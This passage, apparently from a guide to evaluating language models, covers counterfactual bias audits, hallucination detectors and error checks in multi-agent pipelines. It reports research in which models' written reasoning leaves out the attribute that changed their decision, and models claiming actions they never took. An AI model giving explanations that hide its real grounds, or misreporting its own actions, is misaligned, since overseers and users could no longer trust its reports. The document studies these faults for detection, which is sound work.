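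The share of applicants affected by names may differ from 7%, because a language model can give different answers to identical prompts and some of the 70 decisions might have changed anyway. The lender should therefore also submit some applications twice without any change and count how often the decision flips. Opposite biases can also cancel out in the totals. If the model favours group A among builders and group B among nurses, 35 of the changes could favour each group, so the lender should also run the test separately for different kinds of applicant.

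Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 48,048 pairs of male and female résumés per model. If the two résumés received different decisions in 5% of those pairs, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between men and women would be statistically significant. The lender should decide before testing what size of gap matters, as Abdullah X did with the margin of 0.1 standard deviations.

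A name can signal class, age or religion as well as ethnicity, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that conclusions can change with the demographic cue used. It also helps to include a version with no name, because comparing two names can miss an effect they share. In Abdullah X's study, Qwen 3.7 Max treated elite and common surnames similarly but scored profiles 2.7 to 5.8 points lower with any surname than with none.

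Counterfactual pairs can't detect bias that works through the features they hold fixed. The lender's existing credit model receives no names, so swapping them can't reveal bias from stand-in features such as postcode. For that model, the lender still has to compare approval and error rates between real groups.

### Biases that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might hope to find bias by reading it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They use "bias" for any systematic effect of an attribute, whether or not it is unfair. The search works as follows:

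1. **Propose attributes.** A program sorts the cases into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases, but not the tested model's answers, and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. **Build pairs.** For each attribute, the language model writes one version of a case that adds or strengthens it and one that removes it. Another model checks whether the edits changed anything else. This check rejected 42% of the proposed attributes.
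3. **Drop attributes that the model openly uses.** If the tested model cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original cases, the search ends for that attribute.
4. **Test in stages.** The search starts with 20 cases per group and doubles the number at each stage. It applies McNemar's test and reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of those pairs cite the attribute, it drops out.
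5. **Stop early where possible.** The search ends for an attribute once the evidence is strong enough, or once the chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. This saves about a third of the cost.

Testing many attributes produces false findings by chance, so the method divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes tested. With 20 attributes, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, so the lender's result of 0.017 would no longer be significant. Checking the results repeatedly adds more chances for false findings, so the method uses even stricter thresholds for early checks, about 0.00002 halfway through the data in this example.

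Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how many of the seven had each unmentioned bias.

| Task | Towards women | Towards ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336 cases) | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans (2,500 cases) | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
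| University admissions (1,500 cases) | 3 | 4 | none |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every ethnic effect favoured minorities. But the hiring task used only one job, software engineer, so the direction may differ for other jobs. Five repeated searches on one model found a gender bias in the loan task every time and never found two that contradicted each other.

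In the loan task, reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough to detect the bias. In one example, changing a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths. Each explanation is plausible on its own, and neither mentions religion. Across 2,500 pairs, applicants from minority religions were 3.7 points more likely to be approved, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

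To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise particular attributes, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the program that reads the reasoning misclassified ordinary financial language as a mention of the attribute. The check included no unbiased cases, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate. Only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is surprising given the strict thresholds. The intervals may ignore the pairing, which would make them too wide, as in the lender's example.

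A mention of an attribute is also poor evidence that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and then described them as irrelevant. The search still counts this as a mention, so it can discard a bias even when the model wrote that the attribute was irrelevant. An examiner who wants to find every bias should skip the filters on reasoning, test all the attributes and read the explanations afterwards. People must then decide which effects are unfair, since a lender might have a legitimate reason to prefer a clearly written application.

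Asking a model about its attitudes doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and the scores did not reflect the models' behavior in tasks such as writing reference letters. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models that expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on an implicit test.

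### Short tests and realistic use

A decision test can still be a poor guide if its task is unlike the product. Lum and colleagues compared three short tests of gender bias with three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. They scored seven models, from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families, with three measures. Two of them use the shares of male and female results for each of 40 jobs $o$:

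$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o \left|p_o^m - p_o^f\right| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o \left(p_o^m - p_o^f\right)$$

If a model makes every character male in half of the jobs and female in the other half, its skew is 0, which looks ideal, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. The third measure shows how closely the results follow gender stereotypes.

The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three sizes on every short test. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results were also inconsistent across the writing tasks, so a realistic test of stories may be a poor guide to bias in user profiles. These results show that a buyer who relies on short tests could pick the wrong model, though three sizes of one old model family can't establish that short tests never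 work.

Newer models may also respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts recognisable as tests led models to use "he" less and "they" more. The company with the maintenance assistant would do better to take real questions from its logs, change the technician's name or style of English, and compare how often the answers are correct.

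### A caste audit of matchmaking

In *Sima Alunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) applied counterfactual testing to how models rate potential spouses, a decision that most bias benchmarks ignore. Caste, a hereditary social hierarchy in South Asia, still strongly affects whom people marry. The researchers took 200 anonymised profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial website, and made 25 versions of each by combining five castes with five income levels. Five models then rated the candidates from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the viewpoint of a possible bride or groom whose caste was given in the prompt.

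GPT, Gemini and Llama clearly preferred matches within a caste, and ratings generally fell as the two castes grew further apart in the hierarchy. Income did little to compensate. These are estimates for GPT-5-nano when the prompt described a Brahmin man, from the top of the hierarchy, considering a woman:

| | Brahmin woman | Dalit woman | Effect of lowest income instead of highest |
|---|---|---|---|
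| Social acceptance | 9.76 | 6.45 | −0.27 |
| Cultural compatibility | 8.96 | 6.54 | −0.22 |
| Marital stability | 9.09 | 7.46 | −0.61 |

A standard comparison between groups would have missed most of this. In GPT-5-nano, Dalit women scored only 0.09 points below the overall mean when averaged over the three ratings and evaluators of all five castes, because high ratings from Dalit men offset low ones from everyone else. Naik and colleagues found the pattern by testing every combination of evaluator and candidate castes and separating the effect of the candidate's caste from the effect of the two castes matching. But in the small Qwen model, the candidate's caste explained about half of the caste-related variation in social acceptance and cultural compatibility, so simple averages would have revealed more.

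The main uncertainty concerns the prompt, which described the evaluator as someone from a traditional family. A model may be accurately predicting such a family's prejudice, but a matchmaking service that ranked people by these ratings would still put that prejudice into practice. When the prompt also included an instruction to ignore caste and avoid biased viewpoints, Llama 4's gap between same-caste and mixed matches fell from 1.61 to 1.08 points for male evaluators and from 1.41 to 0.93 for female ones. In BharatGPT, a model built for Indian languages, the gap fell only for female evaluators.

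This doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the prompt, because the description of the evaluator was still there and conflicted with the new instruction. A matchmaking company could check its own product by running the same combinations through its real prompt with and without the user's caste.

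## Detecting hallucination in prompts, internal signals and answers

A single call to a language model offers several places to look for hallucination. Suppose a technician asks the maintenance assistant, "What torque do the flange bolts on the P-40 pump need? See the attached photo." The assistant's software searches the manuals and puts the retrieved pages into the prompt, and the model generates an answer token by token. The current manual gives 45 newton-metres (Nm), an older manual gives 60 Nm, and the photo never arrived. Without the manuals, the model would probably guess, as it would with other facts that are rare in its training data.

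### Checking the prompt before the model answers

The easiest fault to catch is missing material. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as a forgotten attachment, an unfilled slot in a template or an earlier conversation that never took place. The right response is to ask for the missing piece. Before calling the model, a company can also run a few lines of code that compare words such as "attached" with the list of files received. This check takes almost no computing time and needs no access to the model, but it misses references that nobody anticipated, such as "the same bolts as last time".

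A false premise is harder to spot because the prompt looks complete. The technician might ask how often to change the P-40's oil filter when the pump doesn't have one. Anthropic tests for this by asking about each premise twice, once directly (does the thing exist?) and once in a question that takes it for granted (how do people usually apply it?). If a model rejects the premise in the direct question but goes along with it in the other, Anthropic scores the pair as dishonest. The published score is the share of premises that a model rejects both ways, so a low score could come from ignorance as well as from deference to the user. Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models compared.

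A developer could turn the same pairing into a live check by calling a model once to list the question's assumptions and again to ask whether each one is true. This adds at least two short calls to every question, and it fails whenever the model also gets the direct question wrong.

Retrieved pages need two checks, because a page may not contain the answer or may contain an outdated one. Search components rank pages by similarity to the question, so the top result for a question about a pump's bolts can describe the right pump but the wrong bolts. A second model can read the question and the page and judge whether the answer is there. To test this model, a developer needs both questions that the page can answer and questions that it can't. SQuAD v2, a public collection of questions about short passages, has both kinds. An outdated manual may not mention that a newer edition exists, so the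 version number and date in the document store are more useful than the page's text for catching it.

A developer with access to a model's activations can also try to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained a probe to do this for Qwen3 models in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). They report macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for questions the model can solve and one for those it can't. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The probe scored 0.71 on mathematics for Qwen3-4B. On science questions, probes and other add-ons scored only 0.51 to 0.56 across the two small Qwen3 models they tested this way.

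If a model can solve 82% of the questions, a rule that always predicts success is useless but still has a macro F1 of about 0.45. The science results are therefore weak, and a company would not want to use them to decide which answers to release.

### Reading token probabilities and training a probe

The model gives every possible next token a probability as it generates an answer. The internal check that needs the least computation reports the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. Suppose the tokens of "Tighten to 60 Nm" have probabilities of 0.55, 0.97, 0.38 and 0.99. The 0.38 for the number is a useful warning, but the average of 0.72 hides it. The 0.55 for the first word means little, because the model could just as well have started with "Use".

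Checking an answer's lowest token probability against a threshold will flag too many long answers if the threshold suits short ones, because a long answer has more chances to include an unlikely token. The check needs no extra model calls where the provider returns token probabilities. Its accuracy depends on the calibration of those probabilities, which post-training can damage.

A probe reads the activations instead. Training one takes four steps, which Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, carried out with Llama 2 7B, an older open model:

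1. **Collect answers and activations.** They had the model answer SQuAD v2 questions and saved the activations from all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens per answer. Each answer takes up about 25 megabytes, so the 10,500 in their training pool need roughly 260 gigabytes.
2. **Label the answers.** Another model, Mistral 7B, judged whether the passage supported each answer. They also made a cheaper label by searching for the known correct answer in the text and, failing that, measuring how similar the two were in meaning.
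3. **Fit a classifier.** The simplest kind is logistic regression, which turns a vector of activations $h$ into a probability of hallucination:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

4. **Test on answers that the probe has not seen.** Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The developer then picks a threshold for $p$ and measures the detection and false alarm rates on separate data.

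A trained probe runs very quickly. Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes took between 1.6 and 6.7 milliseconds per answer, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the answer. Because the model computes its activations before it produces the next token, a probe could in principle stop an answer before the technician sees the wrong number, though Salehmohamed and colleagues have not yet shown this.

If Mistral 7B labels a certain kind of unsupported answer as supported, a probe trained on those labels will learn the same error, and a test set labeled by Mistral 7B won't reveal it. A developer should therefore have people label at least part of the test set.

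### Why broad probes fail on unfamiliar data

A probe can also score well by learning something other than hallucination. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this in RAGTruth, a standard collection of answers that people have checked against source texts. It covers question answering, summarization, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of the question answers and 46% of the summaries.

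A detector that only recognises the data-to-text task will therefore appear to detect hallucinations. The task is easy to recognise because its prompts contain data in a distinctive format. A simple probe on the activations identified these prompts perfectly. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer, regardless of its content, and nothing else. The table compares the rule's AUROC with those of three detectors that use Llama 2 7B's internal signals. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on activations. ReDeEP combines how much the model attends to the source with how strongly its stored knowledge alters the result.

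| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Tuned on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | not applicable |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The blind rule scores 0.50 within each task because it treats all the answers there alike. ReDeEP barely beats it overall and does worse than guessing on data-to-text answers. Logistic regression does best and is still somewhat better than guessing within each task, so the activations contain information about hallucination. But when Dubanowska and colleagues tested the same detectors on SQuAD, all of them performed close to chance, even though SQuAD also consists of questions about a passage.

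Detectors that need no labelled examples can fail in the same way if someone has to tune their settings. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on a third collection, Dolly, with settings chosen for Dolly, but 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models might represent hallucination more consistently. But a score from a single collection can't show that a probe will work on a company's own questions. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing every new detector on data not used to tune it, and comparing it with a simple probe and a rule that uses only surface features. They also suggest detecting narrower faults instead of all hallucinations, such as when the model knows nothing about the thing named in the question. For the maintenance assistant, that might mean a probe that recognises unfamiliar part numbers.

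### Reading an answer through another model

A company that rents its model can't read the model's activations, but it can run a small open model on the finished answer. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) built a detector of this kind in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. The small model reads the source, the question and the answer, and a classifier examines the small model's internal signals. This can work because an unsupported claim is a mismatch between the source and the answer, which another model can detect regardless of which model wrote the answer.

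The most useful signals were the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For answer token $i$, the detector adds up the attention to all the tokens $t$ of the source $S$ and averages the result over the $N_L$ layers and the $N_H$ attention units, or heads, in each layer:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{N_L N_H}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t \in S} \alpha_{i,t}^{l,h}$$

If the current manual is in the prompt and the answer gives 60 Nm, the token "60" may have an unusually low $\tau$. The classifier uses the lowest $\tau$ in the answer, how much $\tau$ varies between tokens and its trend from start to finish, along with many other signals.

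Singh and colleagues tried seven small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, as readers. The readers' best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. The smallest reader scored 0.825, so a company could run the check on modest hardware. The detector did about as well on answers from GPT-4 as on those from open models.

Part of this success may come from the task shortcut, because the scores pool RAGTruth's three tasks and the best version of the classifier was trained only on RAGTruth. The result also doesn't come from the reader's activations alone, because the signals include the score of a ready-made hallucination detector from the company Vectara, which has to be run separately.

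On LLM-AggreFact, a collection that Singh and colleagues kept out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77, which is still clearly better than guessing. An existing claim checker, MiniCheck, did better on the same data, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of sound cases passed) of 75.0%, compared with 67.1% to 69.9% for the seven readers. Singh and colleagues blame document length. They had cut their training sources to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000, and several signals reversed direction as a result. They expect retraining on longer documents to close most of the gap, but haven't tested this.

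For now, a company that has the source text should probably start with a claim checker. Technicians' manuals are likely much longer than 1,200 characters.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another approach needs only the answers themselves. If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently when someone asks again. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure this variation in meaning and ignore differences in wording. A developer samples several answers to the same prompt, with settings that allow the model to vary its choice of tokens. Another model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is:

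$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose five samples give these answers about the pump:

- "45 Nm"
- "Tighten them to 45 Nm."
- "The torque is 45 newton-metres."
- "60 Nm"
- "Use 50 Nm."

Three answers mean 45 Nm, while 60 and 50 appear once each. The entropy is:

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.95$$

Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five different meanings would give $\ln 5$, or 1.61. A check that compared only the wording would also give 1.61 here, because no two answers match exactly. The developer uses labelled examples to choose the value above which the assistant withholds its answer or refers the technician to a person.

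The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned 60 Nm from an old manual in its training data, all five samples may give 60 Nm. The entropy is then 0, as it would be for a correct answer. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of detection methods, describes confident mistakes as a known weakness of uncertainty-based checks.

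Retrieval can make mistakes more consistent. If the search component puts the superseded page in the prompt, every sample will start from the same wrong figure. Rewording the question and searching again for each sample would give the check a better chance of catching the error, because some searches might find the current manual.

Five samples can also agree by chance. A model that gives 60 Nm in 80% of its answers will give it in all five samples about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. A technician who asks for one possible cause of a noisy pump could get five different correct answers.

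The check works with any model that can vary its answers, but it requires four extra answers per question. Grouping the five answers can then take up to ten comparisons. Grouping by overall meaning is too crude for a long answer with many statements, because two answers may agree on the torque and differ on the gasket.

### Checking claims against a source

Claim checking takes the answer apart. A model splits it into statements that can be true or false on their own, finds the relevant passage for each, and decides whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Suppose the assistant writes: "The P-40's flange has eight M12 bolts. Tighten them to 60 Nm in a cross pattern, and fit a new gasket each time." The verdicts depend on which manual the checker uses:

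| Claim | Against the current manual | Against the superseded manual |
|---|---|---|
| The flange has eight M12 bolts | Supported | Supported |
| The torque is 60 Nm | Contradicted | Supported |
| Tighten in a cross pattern | Supported | Supported |
| Fit a new gasket each time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The checker catches the wrong torque if it uses the current manual, even when the model gives that torque in every sample. If it uses the superseded manual, it approves the dangerous claim and may flag the harmless advice about the gasket. Alansari and Luqman describe this kind of check as effective for factual errors but extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge. Checking against the same page that the model read shows only whether the answer follows that page. A check that runs its own search of current editions only could also catch the retrieval error.

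Longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, an answer with ten sound claims has a 40% chance of at least one false flag. The assistant should therefore mark the doubtful claim and leave the rest unchanged. The mark also shows the technician which number to look up.

A detector with a good average score may still raise mostly false flags. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy of 75% could mean, for instance, that it catches 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 25% of supported ones. Singh and colleagues put hallucination rates in specialised retrieval systems at 5% to 20%. In that example, 14% of flags would be correct at a 5% hallucination rate and 43% at a 20% rate. A company needs to measure its own assistant's hallucination rate before deciding what a flag should trigger.

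Claim checking doesn't require access to the model that wrote the answer, but it does require a trustworthy source, one call to split the answer into claims, and usually a search and a judgement for each claim. This extra work may be justified where a single false statement would ruin the result. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, also describes a benchmark of 120 legal tasks in which graders check each document against the task's sources. A document with a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. These checks cover one call at a time, and an error can become harder to detect once several agents have passed it along.

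### Comparing the checks on the same questions

Scores from different datasets don't show which location is best, because the questions, models and share of wrong answers differ. In one of the few direct comparisons, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems and tested how well each check predicted whether the model could solve them. They report macro F1, so their scores can't be compared with the AUROCs for probes.

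| Check | What it reads | Macro F1 | Access | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals that need no training | The question | 0.57 at most | Depends on the signal | No full answer needed |
| Trained self-assessment | The question | 0.80 | Weights, for fine-tuning | About 151 tokens |
| Lowest token probability | One answer | 0.76 | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement among answers | Five answers | 0.78 | Answers only | Four more answers |
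| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 | Answers only | Four more answers and the grouping |

The lowest token probability did nearly as well as the methods that needed five times as many answers. Semantic entropy did no better than simple agreement, probably because mathematics problems end in short results that are easy to compare without judging meaning. The ranking might be different for answers in ordinary prose.

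Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model in self-assessment. The model learned to write a short rationale and then choose between solving the problem and passing it to a stronger system. The reward was +1 when the choice matched the model's record on that problem and −1 when it didn't. In a separate set of runs, this method scored 0.85 and the question probe scored 0.71. A simpler method, fine-tuning on the correct choices alone, left Qwen3-4B with only 13% of its ability to solve the mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning preserved all of it.

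The comparison favors the trained method over the checks on answers. Yang and colleagues labeled a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. If the model solves a problem once and fails four times in different ways, the sampled answers disagree, and an agreement check flags the problem. Under this label, that flag is a mistake, although a user who received one answer would most likely have received a wrong one. The trained method has an advantage because it learned from labels of the same kind. If the label had been whether one particular answer was correct, the checks on answers might have outperformed the trained method.

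Overall accuracy would have been misleading here. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B predicted that it could solve 82.4% of the problems, very close to the true figure of 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem.

For the maintenance assistant, these results suggest starting with token probabilities if the provider returns them, because they come at no extra cost and performed fairly well. Sampling could then be reserved for the most important answers. Neither method replaces checking answers against the current manual, a step the mathematics problems could not test.

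### How developers score hallucination now

Developers also test for hallucination before release. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic separates factual hallucinations, which are errors about the world, from situational ones, which are errors about the model's own circumstances. A wrong torque value is a factual hallucination, while claiming to have checked the pump's sensor log without having access to it is a situational one.

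The two kinds need different checks. A manual may not help to detect a situational error, but the company's software records every tool the model uses. Code can compare the claimed action with that record, which takes far less work than checking a fact. Anthropic tests for such errors with 500 prompts that request an unavailable tool, in addition to the 500 with missing material. Opus 4.8 scored best of the models compared on the prompts with unavailable tools. On those with missing material, it scored below the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and slightly below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though the margins of error overlap. Anthropic built the unavailable-tool prompts from cases where an older model, Opus 4.6, hallucinated, so Opus 4.6's low score on them is partly a result of that selection.

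Anthropic tested models for factual errors with four sets of questions and no search tools. It sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and uncertain, and calculated a net score by subtracting the incorrect from the correct, with declining to answer counted as zero. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest incorrect answers of six models on every set, mainly because it declined more often. Its net scores were about the same as Opus 4.7's. Mythos Preview had the highest net scores because it answered more questions correctly.

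AA-Omniscience, one of the four sets, comes from Artificial Analysis and covers 42 topics. Its headline "hallucination rate" is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know. Consider two invented models that each face 100 questions:

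| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 | 13% |
| Model B | 20 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 16 | 17% |

Model A's hallucination rate is twelve times model B's, yet an answer from model B is more likely to be wrong. A technician judging an answer the model has already given needs the last column. The hallucination rate is a better guide to what a model will do when it doesn't know the answer.

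In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, although Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% of its answers correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is correct minus incorrect, about 12% of its answers were wrong, which implies a hallucination rate between 51% and 63%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rates at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

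The effort setting may change the rate considerably. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives Carbon's rate as 11% at its October launch. The launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are for high effort, so Carbon seems to guess less at medium effort. Buyers should ask for results at the setting they will use.

Comparisons over time need similar care. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from a different set. Dropping questions that nearly every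 model gets right should affect accuracy much more than the hallucination rate, so part of the rise from 51% may be real.

A hallucination rate without a definition is close to meaningless. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the rate as 4.2% and then, later the same day, as 2%. Figures as far apart as 2% and 51% are too different to be measurements of the same quantity. For example, a rate calculated over all answers to ordinary questions would be far lower than one calculated only over questions that the model couldn't answer.

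These closed-book scores don't measure how faithfully a model follows a manual in its prompt. The company could measure that with a few hundred real questions, some that the manuals answer and some that they don't. It should count correct, wrong and declined answers separately for each group, and include a few questions for which the search returns only the superseded page.

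## Where to check facts when several AI agents work in sequence

Some products divide a task among several agents, which are language models that often use tools such as search and pass their output on. A later agent may receive only that output, with nothing to compare a wrong number against, so whoever runs the system has to decide at which handover to check facts.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed 346 wrong figures through a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their measurements are useful, but the experiment favours early checks in several ways.

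### From a wrong number to a wrong explanation

Only the Researcher agent sees the company's official filings, and it extracts figures from them. The Analyst calculates ratios and yearly changes from the Researcher's output, and the Writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words. The Reviewer then checks that the report is internally consistent.

In Singh and Pawar's example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% on the previous year. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer approves the report because the number, the percentage and the explanation are consistent with each other. A rise of 8.3% implies a previous figure of about $65.7 billion, so costs had fallen by 4%.

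For the experiment, a program changed two or three figures in the Researcher's output for each of 140 questions. It shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then read every agent's output. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for suspicious claims without access to sources. A numeric checker, which used no language model, compared the figures with reference answers, evidence from the filings and the Researcher's original text.

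| Output of | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the numeric checker | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' performance falls most at the first handover, where raw figures turn into calculations. A better judge catches more errors, but not all of them. Four other models caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors in the Researcher's output. They did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages, because a large company's costs can be off by 15% and still look plausible. Singh and Pawar don't give a false alarm rate for any judge.

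Part of the decline may come from errors dropping out of the text rather than being disguised. Each rate is a share of all 346 planted errors, including any that had dropped out, and a writer limited to 500 words leaves out many figures. In a second version of the pipeline, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks, 92.2% of the wrong figures were still in the text after the Analyst but only 65.9% after the Writer. A missing figure counts as undetected even though it can't mislead a reader, so Singh and Pawar's figure of 23.7% for errors that survive undetected in the final report is probably too high.

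### Survival with and without checks

Singh and Pawar tested the second pipeline with no check, with a numeric check after the last agent, and with the same check at all three handovers. A handover check marked each wrong figure and passed a correction to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
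| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They also propose a formula for predicting survival. If $s_k$ is the chance that an error escapes the check at handover $k$, the chance that it escapes all the checks in a pipeline of $n$ agents is:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

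The formula predicts 10.6%, but the measured value was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them. Such misses already lower the detection rates used in the formula, so they can't explain much of the gap.

A better explanation is that the three checks missed the same errors. Multiplying the rates assumes that each check is as likely to catch an error the previous checks missed as any other error. The check at the first handover flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the other two added only 1.5 points. No check flagged the remaining 23.1%, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Fewer than that reached the final report, probably because the agents left some of them out anyway. The formula doesn't account for such losses. Without checks, every $s_k$ is 1, so the formula predicts that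 all the errors survive, but 60.7% did.

The escape rates also make late checks look worse than they were. The table adds the share of wrong figures still in the text when each check ran. The last column is an estimate that assumes every flag marked one of those remaining wrong figures.

| Handover | Flagged, as a share of all planted errors | Escape rate $s_k$ | Still in the text | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
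|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

Singh and Pawar interpret the 89.3% escape rate as a sign that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are in the prose. But three-quarters of the wrong figures had already disappeared before the prose was checked, so that check could have flagged at most about a quarter of the total. It still did worse than the earlier checks, though by much less than the escape rates suggest.

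Oddly, 70.2% of the wrong figures remained in the Analyst's output after a check had flagged 75.4% of them. Some agents may have ignored the correction, and others may have repeated the wrong number while saying it was wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes the second problem in a system where three agents plan a trip. A checker that reads messages between agents has to distinguish making a false claim from reporting another agent's false claim.

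### Location or the power to repair

The check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it. Since it changed no reports, the 2.3-point difference from the pipeline without checks must be due to chance or to differences between runs. The experiment therefore compares checks that could lead to a repair with one that could not. A fair test of where to put checks would let the end check send the report back for correction.

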